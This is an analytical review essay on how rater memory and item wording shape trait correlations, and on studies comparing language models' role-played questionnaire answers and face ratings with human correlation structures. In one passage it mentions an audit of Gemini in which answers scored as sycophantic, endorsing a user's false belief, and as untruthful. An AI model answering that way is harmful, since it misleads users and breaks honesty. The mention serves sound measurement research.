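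In 1979, Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven studies that allowed this comparison. Romer and Revelle report that the correlations from memory had an average correlation of 0.75 with the similarity judgements but only 0.25 with the record. The similarity judgements correlated with the record at 0.26. The similarity judgements therefore accounted for roughly 56% of the variation in the memory correlations, and the record of what people had done accounted for about 6%.

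### Objections to the behaviour record

Shweder and D'Andrade wrote their 1979 review in reply to a critique by the personality psychologist Jack Block, Daniel Weiss and Avril Thorne. The critics had argued that the way researchers define their categories can change how behaviours correlate, and that counting acts is not enough to measure a complex psychological quality. Shweder and D'Andrade answered that this was "true but beside the point". They said they were not trying to measure personality, and that nobody could tell whether memory had distorted something unless it was simple to count.

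They were right that detecting distortion takes a record that doesn't depend on memory, but such a record can still give the wrong correlations. Romer and Revelle showed how the way observers filled in their forms could cause this. In most such research, the observer assigns each act to the one category that fits best. If Rick is self-confident at a meeting, the observer ticks "dominant", and Rick gets a zero for "extraverted", although the act was to some extent both.

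Assigning each act to only one category creates negative correlations through arithmetic alone. Suppose eight people each perform one act, and each act falls into a different one of eight categories. Every category then has a single 1 and seven 0s, and the correlation between any two of them is −1/7, or −0.14. With k categories it is −1/(k − 1), which gets closer to zero as k grows. The observer could instead rate the same acts on all eight categories, from 2 for the best fit down to −2 for the opposite. If the categories form a circle, with similar ones next to each other, the scores for "dominant" across the eight people are 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0 and 1. The neighbouring category, "extraverted", has the same scores shifted by one place. The products of the paired scores add up to 8 and the squares of each set add up to 12, so the correlation is 8/12, or 0.67.

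To test this, Romer and Revelle gave eight graduate students 32 one-sentence descriptions of eight fictional men. Four students assigned each description to one category, and the other four rated it on all eight. Both groups then rated the men from memory. The three-way comparison gave very different results for the two groups:

| Average correlation between tables | Similarity and memory | Similarity and record | Record and memory |
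| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shweder and D'Andrade's seven studies | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Romer and Revelle, one category per act | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Romer and Revelle, all categories rated | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

When raters assigned each act to one category, their records showed the pattern that Shweder and D'Andrade had blamed on memory. The pattern disappeared when raters scored each act on every category. Random error doesn't explain the difference, because Cronbach's alpha was high for both kinds of record, at 0.85 and 0.91. Romer and Revelle also checked whether similarity in the words' meaning further influenced recall. If similarity affected memory only through the record, the two should correlate at 0.71 × 0.91, or 0.65. The actual correlation was 0.63.

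The experiment shows that the form of the record can create the appearance of distortion, but it is weaker evidence about the earlier studies. Each group had only four students, and they read sentences that already contained trait words, so they never had to interpret an act. In Shweder and D'Andrade's later study, three observers watched a video of four family members and could use more than one category per act. Romer and Revelle suspect that the observers rarely used more than one, since similar categories correlated at −0.17 on average in the record and 0.31 in memory. That is plausible, but each correlation was based on only four people, so the record was very imprecise anyway.

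One student's results also fit Shweder and D'Andrade's view better than Romer and Revelle's summary suggests. This student rated every category, but the ratings from memory barely correlated with the ratings made on the spot (0.11), while the two correlation matrices matched at 0.92. The student may have remembered eight characters but attached them to the wrong names, or may have forgotten most of them and rebuilt the ratings from knowledge of how the words relate. Comparing the correlation matrices can't show which happened, for the same reason that it couldn't reveal the backwards rater in the earlier example.

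Peter Borkenau and Fritz Ostendorf tested the argument on real behaviour in *Retrospective estimates of act frequencies* (1987). They filmed eight groups of six men discussing controversial topics. Five judges watched each discussion and then estimated how often each man had done things in 16 categories. Four other judges coded each act as soon as they saw it. Two of them assigned it to exactly one category, and the other two rated how typical it was of each of the 16. The structure of the estimates from memory was much closer to that of the typicality ratings than to that of the single-category codes.

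Borkenau and Ostendorf called their explanation systematic overlap. "Why don't you phone her?" is both a suggestion and advice, so anyone who often says such things will score highly on both. Thomson's dice tests correlated for the same reason, because they had some dice in common. If half the acts that count as advice also count as suggestions, and vice versa, the two totals will correlate at about 0.5 even if the acts are otherwise unrelated, so a rater can report that correlation without distorting anything.

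This result depends on how researchers compare the structures. A companion study in German, *Untersuchungen zur faktoriellen Struktur retrospektiv geschätzter und on-line kodierter Verhaltensfrequenzen* (1987), again used eight discussion groups, 16 categories and both kinds of coding, but compared the factors in each set of scores instead of the correlations. The estimates from memory came closest to the record in which coders could assign only one category per act, which is the opposite of what systematic overlap predicts. Overlap clearly can produce correlations, but the two studies together leave it uncertain how much of the structure in memory it explains.

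### Whether similarity is only about words

Shweder and D'Andrade treated judgements of similarity as a measure of language, but people may judge two words to be similar because the traits they describe occur together. Someone asked whether "moody" and "tense" are similar may think of the moody people she knows, notice that most of them are tense, and answer yes. Her answer would then reflect what she knows about people, so similarity judgements would be expected to match ratings even if the ratings were accurate.

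Michael Gara and Seymour Rosenberg tested this possibility in 1981. According to *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings* (Semin and Greenslade, 1985), Gara and Rosenberg found that judgements of similar meaning reflected both the features two traits share and how often people believed the traits occurred together. The high correlation between similarity judgements and ratings from memory could therefore have arisen because the words shaped the ratings, or because experience of people shaped both. The three-way comparison can separate these explanations only if its record of behaviour is sound, because only that record can show whether the behaviours really go together.

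Semin and Greenslade's own experiment suggests that the influence of words depends on the kind of word. They asked 225 students to imagine a person in a situation such as a pub or a seminar. The students rated how often the person would do ten things, including joking, smoking and disagreeing, and how well six adjectives applied, including "lively" and "reserved". Another 30 students judged how similar the words were. The average correlation between these similarity judgments and the structure of the ratings was 0.83 for the adjectives and 0.24 for the verbs.

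They concluded that raters use verbs to distinguish what people do and adjectives to interpret what people are like, so the distortion came from the choice of terms rather than a general weakness of human thought. Some of the gap may exist because six adjectives make only 15 pairs, several of them obvious near-synonyms or opposites, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The students also had no real person to observe, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either set of ratings was accurate. But the difference is large enough to suggest that wording is a stronger rival explanation for trait questionnaires than for records of specific acts.

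After the main studies, Borkenau gave the example of school grades and intelligence, which people expect to go together although the terms don't mean the same thing. This expectation seems to be a belief about the world, which would make it hard to explain for anyone who thinks such expectations come from language. Krahé and Semin replied (*In search of explanations*) that similarity of meaning still explained personality judgements more adequately and more simply than the idea that people reason like informal statisticians.

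### What carries over to models

Srivastava writes in *The Five-Factor Model Describes the Structure of Social Perceptions* that researchers eventually disproved the extreme version of the hypothesis, which held that personality structure exists only in the minds of raters. Jack Block was among its main critics. But Srivastava thinks personality psychologists then went too far the other way and treated ratings as direct measures of the people rated. As far as he knows, nobody has ever recovered the five factors without relying on human perception. Even studies of behaviour or genes have used items written to make sense to other people, or self-report questionnaires.

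Srivastava compares this to seeing colour. Reports of colour correspond well to wavelengths of light, but the visual system also creates relations among colours. Trait ratings may likewise reflect both the people rated and the rater, and researchers never agreed on how much each contributes. They also didn't settle whether a rater who relies on overlap in meaning is making a mistake. Romer and Revelle hold that a friendly act is by definition less hostile.

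Researchers can apply the three-way comparison to language models with few changes. A model's scores replace the ratings from memory, and a wording baseline replaces judged similarity. The record of behaviour is harder to replace. In Liu and colleagues' role-playing experiment, the human scores were people's ratings of themselves, which are also ratings from memory. They are the right standard for a model meant to predict how people fill in questionnaires. But if similar wording influenced those self-ratings, a model that relied on wording would match them better, and the match would be poor evidence that the model had grasped how anxiety and stress are related in people's lives.

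Gosling, John and colleagues (1998) note that even psychologists who set out to study personality through everyday acts have often asked people to recall how frequently they did things, and have less often had independent observers record the acts as they occurred. Jack Block criticised relying on recall because it assumes the recollections are accurate.

For a model that scores texts, an independent record is easier to get, but it can go wrong in the way that Romer and Revelle described. In the audit of Gemini, answers that scored as more sycophantic also tended to score as less truthful. An answer that endorses a user's false belief is both sycophantic and untruthful. If a person checking the answers had to file each one under a single fault, the two faults would look unrelated or even opposed, and the judge's correlation would look like halo. A checker who could mark both faults might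 find that some of the correlation is in the answers.

Romer and Revelle's ideal was a separate observer for each category, so that no observer's ideas about how the categories relate could affect the record. They thought this was perhaps utopian for live behaviour, but it is more practical for transcripts, since any number of people can read the same text and each check it for one fault. Separate readers wouldn't remove halo completely, because a generally bad answer could make a bad impression on all of them, much as good and bad acts affected Kim and colleagues' single-trait raters. That impression has less room to affect a count of faults, such as false statements, than a score from 1 to 10.

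## Studies that compare models' correlations with people's

Liu and colleagues' role-playing experiment is the most detailed comparison of models' correlations with people's, and it led to the boldest conclusion. The 816 participants were Chinese and answered online during the COVID-19 pandemic. The models had to predict nine questionnaires, which covered stress, coping, anxiety, self-compassion, resilience, intolerance of uncertainty, emotion regulation, perceived risk and sense of the future.

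The researchers tested 12 versions of seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models saw no examples of how anyone had answered the nine questionnaires. After a model had role-played all 816 people, the researchers correlated the five trait scores with its predicted scores and compared these correlations with the human ones.

Gemini's correlations followed the human pattern closely, with a straight line accounting for 92% of their variation (R² = 0.92). They were also stronger than the human ones. The slope was 1.42, so a human correlation of 0.40 corresponded to about 0.57 for Gemini. Every model had a slope above 1, which Liu and colleagues called structural amplification. When they left out the Big Five and correlated Gemini's predicted scores only with one another, the slope was 1.41 and the R² was 0.91.

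The slope hardly changed when they shuffled the 20 items (1.41) or asked for each answer in a separate prompt (1.42). The separate prompts are a useful check, because a model that answers a whole questionnaire at once might keep its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. They don't rule out a general impression, though, since a model that reads the same 20 answers each time could form the same impression each time.

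To test whether similar wording could explain the results, Liu and colleagues built a baseline from a re-ranking model, which search engines use to score how relevant a document is to a query. The model scored how closely each Big Five item matched each item on the other questionnaires. To predict a person's answer to an item about tension, the baseline weighted the person's 20 Big Five answers by these scores and added them up, reversing the direction for reverse-scored items. Compared with people's correlations, the baseline's had a slope of 0.99 and an R² of only 0.52.

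Liu and colleagues interpreted these results as evidence of psychological reasoning. The gap between R² values of 0.92 and 0.52 is evidence that wording isn't the whole explanation, though a better measure of wording might narrow it. Hsu and colleagues found something similar with other models and questionnaires. When they controlled for item similarity, the match between the models' correlations and the human ones weakened by less than 0.01 on average.

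Liu and colleagues also treated the slope itself as evidence, but this part of their argument is much weaker, because simple statistical methods produce slopes above 1 too. They argued that the baseline, with a slope near 1, merely reproduced the structure of its input, while the language models built an idealised version of human psychology. They also found that models with steeper slopes predicted people's scores better (R² = 0.95), and concluded that amplification was "not an artifact but a core functional mechanism".

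### Why predictions exaggerate correlations

Suppose a researcher predicts anxiety from the five traits by least squares, which chooses the weights that give the smallest total squared error. Each person's real anxiety is the prediction plus an error. The error is uncorrelated with every trait, because otherwise different weights would give a smaller total squared error. So each trait has the same covariance (a correlation before scaling) with predicted anxiety as with real anxiety.

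The predictions vary less than the real scores do. If R is the multiple correlation, meaning the correlation between predicted and real scores, then the standard deviation of the predictions is R times that of the real scores. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so dividing by the smaller one gives:

correlation of a trait with predicted anxiety = its correlation with real anxiety / R

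For example, suppose anxiety correlates at 0.60 with neuroticism and −0.30 with extraversion, and the two traits are uncorrelated. R is √(0.36 + 0.09), or 0.67, so predicted anxiety will correlate at 0.89 with neuroticism and −0.45 with extraversion. Both correlations are 1.49 times the real ones, so the pattern is intact and the slope is 1.49. Because R is never more than 1, a least-squares prediction never correlates more weakly with an input than the real outcome does, and every nonzero correlation is too strong unless the prediction is perfect. This happens because real anxiety also depends on things that can't be predicted from the traits, such as an exam next week or a sick parent, and the prediction leaves them out.

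Correlations between two predicted scores can grow even more. Suppose stress and loneliness each correlate at 0.50 with neuroticism and at 0.25 with each other. Neuroticism accounts for all of that 0.25, since 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. Someone who knows only a person's neuroticism score will predict both stress and loneliness to be half that score, in standard deviations. The two predictions are identical for every person, so they correlate perfectly, although the real correlation is 0.25.

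Predictions of different questionnaires from the same five traits tend to be too strongly correlated, even if only those traits connect the questionnaires. This could help explain the slope of 1.41 among the predicted questionnaires, which Liu and colleagues describe as confirming that the model builds a coherent psychological network. But if stress and loneliness also shared a cause unrelated to the traits, such as living alone, the predictions would miss it, and their correlation could be too weak.

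Liu and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a test they ran for another purpose. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the predictions of an ordinary linear regression, and its slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12. The five language models for which they list figures had slopes from 1.38 to 1.62. So the regression exaggerated correlations about as much as the language models did, although it contains no explanation of why anxious people feel stressed.

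The link between slope and accuracy also has a simple explanation. Suppose that a model's predictions consist of the best possible prediction mixed with variation unrelated to either the traits or the person's real scores. The extra variation weakens the predictions' correlations with the traits and with the real scores by the same factor, which we can call q. The slope is then q/R, and the accuracy is q × R. Dividing accuracy by slope gives R², which depends on the questionnaires and not on the model. In Liu and colleagues' figures, this ratio is almost constant:

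| Model | Slope | Accuracy (average correlation with real scores) | Accuracy / slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.38 | 0.376 | 0.272 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.41 | 0.374 | 0.265 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1.52 | 0.418 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.56 | 0.432 | 0.277 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.62 | 0.442 | 0.273 |

The calculation is idealised, since R differs between questionnaires, but it explains the near-perfect relation without assuming that exaggeration helps a model predict. A model whose answers contain less irrelevant variation will have both a steeper slope and better accuracy.

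To reach an R² of 0.92, the language models must already have learned which traits go with which questionnaires, because, unlike the regression, they had no access to people's real answers to the nine questionnaires. But they could have learned this as a table of correlations. When the traits are unrelated to one another, the least-squares weights are the correlations between the traits and the questionnaire. A model that had memorised those correlations could multiply each trait score by its correlation, add up the results, and produce both the right pattern and a slope above 1.

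### Random error in people's answers

Liu and colleagues explain the slope differently. In their view, a model acts as an "idealized participant" that doesn't lose attention, misread items or have passing moods. In people, these add noise that weakens correlations (attenuation), so they think the model's correlations are closer to the true ones.

Measurement error in the people's scores is roughly large enough to account for the slope of 1.42. The average alpha was 0.75 for the people and 0.87 for the models. If every human score had a reliability of 0.75, correcting for attenuation would divide each human correlation by 0.75 and lower the slope to 1.42 × 0.75, or about 1.07. Liu and colleagues corrected for attenuation using a separate alpha for each scale and found that the models' slopes clustered around 1.0.

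They also picked out a more attentive group, the 309 participants who had never answered unusually fast. The correlations among the Big Five traits were 1.08 times as strong in this group as in the full sample. This suggests that careless answers weaken correlations, but the effect is small compared with a slope of 1.42. The experiment with added noise is less informative. Noise would lower the slope of any predictor, so the result doesn't explain why the slope was high to begin with.

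Another problem with the correction is that the Big Five scores in the model's correlations are the participants' own answers, errors included, so only the predicted scores could be free of human error. If we correct for error in the predicted questionnaires alone, the slope falls only to 1.42 × √0.75, or 1.23.

More importantly, a prediction leaves out real differences between people as well as random error. For example, someone may be anxious because a parent is sick. Her anxiety is real, but nothing in her 20 personality answers reveals the illness. The example of stress and loneliness had no random error, and the correlation still rose from 0.25 to 1. A corrected slope could therefore be 1.0 only because the variation missing from the predictions happens to be about as large as the random error in the human scores.

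Hsu and colleagues got a different result using data from 272 Taiwanese students, with each of seven questionnaires in turn serving as the input for predicting the others. Their smallest models had slopes of about 0.5, so not all models exaggerate. In the formula above, these models probably added so much irrelevant variation that q was smaller than R. Models with at least 7 billion adjustable weights did exaggerate, and their slopes were still between 1.19 and 1.39 after correction for attenuation. Hsu and colleagues conclude that filtering out noise can't fully explain the exaggeration.

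This conclusion depends on which scores go into the calculation. The figures of 1.19 to 1.39 come from treating each questionnaire as a single score. The same data also divide into 16 subscales, and Hsu and colleagues repeated the correction while leaving out the less reliable ones:

| Human scores included | Number of correlations | Corrected slope, average for larger models |
| --- | --- | --- |
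| All 16 subscales | 116–120 | 0.79 |
| 12 subscales with alpha of at least 0.60 | 62–66 | 0.92 |
| 9 subscales with alpha of at least 0.70 | 36 | 0.94 |
| 5 subscales with alpha of at least 0.80 | 10 | 1.30 |
| Seven whole questionnaires | 21 | 1.26 |

Hsu and colleagues distrust the low figures because some subscales have only two items, for which alpha is unstable and probably too low, so the correction inflates the human correlations. For example, with reliabilities of 0.30 and 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.71. They are right about the two-item scales, but the slope is also below 1 for the nine subscales that reach a reliability of 0.70, a common standard. It rises to 1.30 only when four more are dropped, leaving ten correlations. The analysis of whole questionnaires has a different weakness, because it combines five distinct traits into one Big Five score. Overall,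 the evidence that exaggeration remains after the correction is weak.

If the two studies really do differ, the 1/R formula may explain why. A single questionnaire about life satisfaction or loneliness provides less information about a person than 20 items covering five traits, so R would be lower and the exaggeration greater. Hsu and colleagues also suspect that the difference comes from the study design, since their correlations were not all projections from the Big Five.

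They also ran a simulation that supports the statistical explanation. They generated artificial scores with known correlations, embedded them in noisy data, and recovered them with ridge regression, a variant of least squares that penalises large weights. The slope was between 1.03 and 1.11 with little noise, and between 1.39 and 1.56 with a lot. The regression reproduced the pattern almost exactly every time, so noisier inputs mainly increased the exaggeration.

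For pairs of subscales that were uncorrelated in the human data, the models Hsu and colleagues tested typically produced a correlation of about 0.10, an error that a slope doesn't describe. Random error can't explain this, because correcting a correlation of zero for attenuation leaves it at zero. A tendency to agree with every statement or a slight general impression of the person could explain it, but the study wasn't designed to tell these apart.

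### How much the model knows about a person

If exaggeration depends on R, it should change with the information in the prompt. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) varied that information. A digital twin is a language model that answers as a particular real person, based on data about them. In one study, four models filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire as twins of people from a dataset of 2,058 Americans. The twins received one of seven sets of information, from demographics alone to demographics plus the person's answers to all the other psychological questionnaires and to a set of reasoning and decision problems.

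More information made the twins more accurate, but relevance mattered more than quantity. When the twins were given all the available information, their answers to individual items correlated with the person's real answers at 0.38 to 0.49. Using only the questionnaires most closely related to the Big Five worked almost as well (0.40 to 0.48). Using only demographics produced correlations of 0.09 to 0.13.

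Zhang and Ma also correlated the twins' trait scores with the people's real scores on other questionnaires. These are some of the results, with ranges across the four models. Need for cognition is enjoyment of hard thinking, and vertical collectivism is willingness to put duty to one's group above one's own wishes.

| Correlation between | People | Twins with full information | Twins with demographics only |
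| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuroticism and depression | 0.62 | 0.73 to 0.82 | 0.22 to 0.33 |
| Neuroticism and anxiety | 0.51 | 0.58 to 0.66 | 0.11 to 0.19 |
| Openness and need for cognition | 0.62 | 0.70 to 0.83 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Openness and vertical collectivism | −0.04 | 0.00 to 0.05 | −0.29 to −0.27 |

The same models exaggerate the first three correlations when given full information about a person and understate them when given only demographics. With full information, the prompt included the person's answers about depression, so the model partly predicted the twin's neuroticism score from those answers, and the score correlated with them too strongly. With only demographics, the twin's neuroticism score could reflect little of the person's depression, because demographics don't reveal much about it.

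The last row shows a different kind of error. In the human data, openness is almost uncorrelated with vertical collectivism. The twins given only demographics must have inferred low openness from characteristics that are more common among people high in vertical collectivism. The resulting correlation looks like a stereotype, and it disappeared once the models had better information.

Pattern and size can respond differently to a lack of information. The neuroticism scores from one of the models, Gemma 4, illustrate this. Across 18 of the other scales, the correlations Zhang and Ma report work out as follows:

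| | Full information | Demographics only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of pattern (correlation with the human correlations) | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Slope | 1.11 | 0.45 |
| Mean absolute error (average size of the gap from the human correlation) | 0.04 | 0.16 |

So Gemma got the pattern for neuroticism mostly right even when it was given only demographics, though its correlations were less than half as strong as people's. A study that reported only the similarity of pattern would make these demographics-only twins look quite good. The slope also more than doubled when the prompt changed, so it is a poor measure of how a model represents psychology in general.

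Zhang and Ma also found that the twins' answers were bunched towards the average, as least-squares predictions would be. The spread of such predictions is R times the real spread, so if R is 0.5, people will seem half as different from one another as they are. The bunching could have other causes, such as training that favours moderate answers.

### Same clusters, different loadings

Correlations between whole scales can match even if the items within each scale behave differently. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. Zhang and Ma tested for this using networks like those in the debate over depression, which link two items if they remain correlated after controlling for all the others. They checked whether the items formed the same clusters in people's and twins' answers, and then whether each item was tied to its cluster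 equally strongly in both.

Gemma's answers to the 44-item questionnaire formed the five expected clusters in all seven conditions, including one in which it received only the person's responses to the reasoning and decision problems. In that condition, its answers to individual items correlated with the real answers at just 0.05, so they reflected almost nothing about the person's personality. Passini and Norman's students also produced the five factors when rating strangers. In both cases, the structure came from the raters, so the clusters are no evidence that they judged anyone correctly.

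A harder test was whether the items' loadings, which measure how strongly each item is tied to its factor, were the same for people and twins. None of the comparisons between people and twins passed. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, which were often stronger in the twins' answers. The differences recurred most in neuroticism and openness. A twin's openness score may therefore correlate with need for cognition much as a person's does but combine the openness items differently. Zhang and Ma conclude that similar correlations with other scales don't establish that two scores measure the same thing.

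The results were somewhat better in a second dataset, with 702 Americans and a 60-item questionnaire, where fewer than half of the items had different loadings. But the human answers didn't divide neatly into the five traits, and the researchers had to remove items (14 of the 60 in one example) to obtain comparable clusters. The remaining items were the ones that already clustered the same way for people and twins, which makes the better result less impressive.

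### Ratings of faces

Gürkan, Njoki and Suchow (2025), in *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI*, used photographs rather than the text about a person that models worked from in all of these studies. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate the faces of 60 men and 60 women on 13 traits, with the same instructions that an international project had given people in 11 world regions.

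The psychologists Nikolaas Oosterhof and Alexander Todorov proposed in 2008 that people judge faces mainly on two dimensions, valence (roughly how good or trustworthy a face looks) and dominance (how powerful it looks). They found these dimensions with principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variation, then the combination that captures the most of what is left, and so on.

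Gürkan and colleagues counted a model as reproducing the theory if trustworthiness loaded above 0.7 on the first component and below 0.5 on the second, and dominance did the reverse. All three models met this standard, with trustworthiness loading at 0.81 to 0.87 on the first component and dominance at 0.85 to 0.87 on the second.

The standard is lenient because it checks only two of the 13 traits, and models can meet it even when a loading has the opposite sign from people's. In Oosterhof and Todorov's data, dominant faces looked slightly worse on the first component (a loading of −0.24), but in the models' ratings they looked slightly better (0.12 to 0.39).

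A comparison of all 13 loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is the cosine similarity between two lists of loadings, gave a less favourable result. The models' congruence with every world region was 0.97 or 0.98 for the first component but between 0.65 and 0.79 for the second, a range that Gürkan and colleagues class as "not similar". They suggest that a third component, which appeared for the models and for most regions, may have absorbed some of the variation. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because Gemini's and Claude's are identical for all 11 regions, even though the two models' loadings differ.

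The difference between the results for the two components is some evidence against the view that the models understand the structure of social judgement. A general impression of whether a face looks nice would be enough to produce the first component. The second requires a distinction beyond nice and nasty, and the models' second component didn't match that of any region.

Even a perfect match would mean something different for faces than for questionnaires. People who rate photographs of strangers can judge trustworthiness only from looks, so the correlations between their ratings describe how people form impressions. A model that reproduced those correlations would have learned what people think a trustworthy face looks like, but not necessarily anything about trustworthy people.

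### What a matching matrix can rule out

Agreement between correlation matrices can still eliminate some explanations. A rater that relied only on a good or bad impression of each person (a halo effect) would rate empathic people as agreeable and calm, because agreeableness is flattering and neuroticism is unflattering. In Zhang and Ma's human data, people who scored high on empathy were more agreeable (a correlation of 0.30) but also somewhat more neurotic (0.17). The twins with full information showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.40 for agreeableness and 0.11 to 0.16 for neuroticism. So a halo effect can't be the only source of the twins' scores, though it may contribute.

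Agreement can also show that a model has learned facts about how dimensions go together, as the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment clearly had. To test whether a model does more than apply those facts, researchers could compare it with a predictor that does nothing else. They could build one by collecting published correlations between the Big Five and each questionnaire and using them as weights on the same 20 answers. Like the language model, this predictor would have no access to the participants' other answers and would exaggerate correlations for the same statistical reasons, so it is a fairer standard than a slope of 1. It is also harder to beat than a re-ranking model.

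If a language model did no better than this table, its correlations would give no reason to think it had learned more than the table contains. If it did better, the most informative cases would be those where the published correlations don't apply, such as an unusual population or a questionnaire that nobody has studied. The questionnaire studies here mostly used well-known scales and didn't select groups in which the usual relations don't hold, so a model could have done well by recalling published correlations.

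## How much of the structure is in the wording of the items

Liu and colleagues argued for psychological reasoning partly on the grounds that language models had outperformed a wording baseline. The strength of this evidence depends on how well a good baseline can perform. Researchers have built many wording baselines since 2014, and these account for anything from almost none to most of the variation in human correlations.

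Most baselines take the cosine similarity of each pair of item embeddings and correlate these similarities with the human correlations. The researcher first has to adjust for items that score in opposite directions, and this adjustment can determine the result.

### Opposites that look alike

Suppose a questionnaire on extraversion has three items: "I am the life of the party", "I make friends easily" and "I keep in the background". Hommel and Arslan (2025) report in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text* that a popular embedding model gives the first item a similarity of 0.32 to the second and 0.35 to the third, its opposite. The other numbers in this table are made up for illustration.

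| Pair | Similarity | Similarity after using the scoring key | Human correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life of the party, make friends | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Life of the party, keep in the background | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.60 |
| Make friends, keep in the background | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.45 |

The raw similarities correlate with the human correlations at −0.24, so this baseline predicts in the wrong direction. The scoring key marks the third item as counting against extraversion, and changing the sign of the two similarities that involve it raises the correlation to above 0.99. This improvement comes almost entirely from the key, which psychologists wrote, rather than from the text of the items. If every pair had the same similarity of 0.33, changing the same two signs would also give 0.99.

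Real questionnaires have the same problem. *semanticfa* (2026), a software paper, compared embeddings of the items in a personality questionnaire with people's answers. Pairs of items that measured the same trait in the same direction had an average similarity of 0.71, and the average for pairs that measured it in opposite directions was only 0.12 lower. In a factor analysis of the similarities, positive statements about sociability and warmth loaded on one factor, and statements about lacking some quality loaded on another. The phrasing of a statement therefore partly determined which factor it loaded on.

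One remedy is to rewrite the reversed items. *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales* (2026) used ChatGPT to turn them into positive statements before embedding them, but this method still needs a scoring key to identify which items to rewrite.

In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) got negative values without a key. They averaged the embeddings of all the items in a questionnaire and subtracted this average from each one. This is meant to remove the general features of language that the items share, which make every pair look alike.

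They tested the method on a 57-item values questionnaire, with three items for each of 19 dimensions, such as hedonism and conformity. The similarities between dimensions correlated at 0.74 with the correlations in human data from 49 countries, accounting for 55% of the variation. This is a good result for a method that uses no human answers, although it uses the scoring key to group the items into dimensions.

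A negative similarity, however, may only mean that two items are less alike than is usual for the questionnaire. After the subtraction, the embeddings add up to zero, so some similarities have to be negative. Three unrelated items with embeddings of equal length would each have a similarity of −0.5 to the other two. With k such items, the figure is −1/(k − 1), as it was for Romer and Revelle's observers, who had to file each act under one category. For 57 items it is only −0.02, which hardly affects the main result. Pellert and colleagues also found that subtraction widened the range of similarities on three personality questionnaires. The wider range doesn't show that the negative values fell on the right pairs, and the researchers accept that reversed items need a better method.

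They also accept that the training data for their embedding models may have included the questionnaire and its theory. They doubt that this matters much, partly because they didn't tell the models what they were looking for. That isn't very reassuring, because a model whose training data often listed three items under the same heading could give them similar embeddings without any instructions.

### A theory that starts from the questions

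Some psychologists think that the meaning of the items is the main source of correlations in many surveys of people. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) call this the semantic theory of survey response in *Predicting Survey Responses*. For example, anyone who agrees that today is Monday will also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday, and someone who likes working at a company will probably deny wanting to leave. These answers correlate because of what the sentences mean, so a psychologist who finds a factor behind them may have found only an overlap in meaning. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* explains that the theory is about how answers relate to each other and doesn't predict how high anyone will score.

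This resembles Shweder and D'Andrade's view that raters rely on the similarity of words, but it doesn't require anyone to misremember. People could be answering truthfully and keeping their answers consistent.

Arnulf and colleagues tested the theory with two text algorithms that predate today's language models. One learned from newspaper, business and press-release texts which words appear in similar contexts, and the other used a lexical database. Both can score two items as similar even when the items share no words. The first, for example, gives "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" a similarity of 0.80. A wording baseline therefore measures something closer to meaning than to vocabulary.

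| Survey | People who answered | Variation in human correlations explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leadership | 1,649 in a financial company | 79% |
| Leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 255 in a research agency | 53% |
| Several theories of leadership, with motivation and outcomes | 981 in the Norwegian armed forces | 47% |
| Big Five personality | 5,332 business students | 0.4% |

The 79% is less impressive than it looks because, as in the example with three items, some of the success came from people who already knew which items were opposites. The leadership questionnaire has two scales about passive or absent managers, and the algorithms couldn't detect that these were bad things. Arnulf and colleagues therefore made the similarities between these scales and the others negative by hand. They had theoretical reasons to do this, and they got 255 of the 264 negative correlations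 right.

When Arnulf and colleagues added the scales the items belonged to as a predictor in the regression, the share explained rose to between 68% and 87% in the three workplace surveys. The predicted average correlations between scales were then identical to the real ones. A regression with a separate term for each pair of scales always reproduces these averages, whatever the items are about, though Arnulf and colleagues present the match as a striking result.

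They had expected the theory to fail for personality, because the designers of such tests try to avoid near-synonyms. The algorithms were probably also part of the reason it failed. Ravenda, Preti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs*, compared ten embedding models on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that about a million people had answered. They measured how well the similarities between items' embeddings matched the correlations between people's answers. Within each trait, the average correlation between the two ranged from 0.20 for BERT to 0.69 for one of OpenAI's embedding models. On a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress, the range was 0.50 to 0.77. Every model was tested on the same items and answers, so the apparent importance of wording depended heavily on which model produced the embeddings.

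In *Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts*, Hamada, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to rate how similar questionnaire items were in meaning. When they grouped the items of 43 questionnaires by these ratings, about 66% landed in the category that experts had assigned, compared with 32% for random grouping. An ordinary embedding model did about as well, so the task gave no evidence that GPT-4 understood the items more deeply.

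Hamada and colleagues then used GPT-4's ratings to predict how eight dimensions, including positive emotion and general distress, correlate in people. Predictions based on the mean similarity between the items of two dimensions correlated at 0.41 with the human correlations. Using the median instead raised this to 0.73, and the share of variation explained from 17% to 53%. With only eight dimensions, it's hard to know which figure would hold up elsewhere.

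### Whether meaning is separate from knowledge

Drawing on a decade of such studies, Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon (2024) argue in *Measuring the menu, not the food* that much psychological research has measured how people talk about leadership or motivation and mistaken this for the things themselves. They also describe a study in which the first four or five answers to the leadership questionnaire predicted the next 40 fairly precisely. If so, a model role-playing respondents could do well on such a questionnaire just by keeping each person's answers consistent in meaning.

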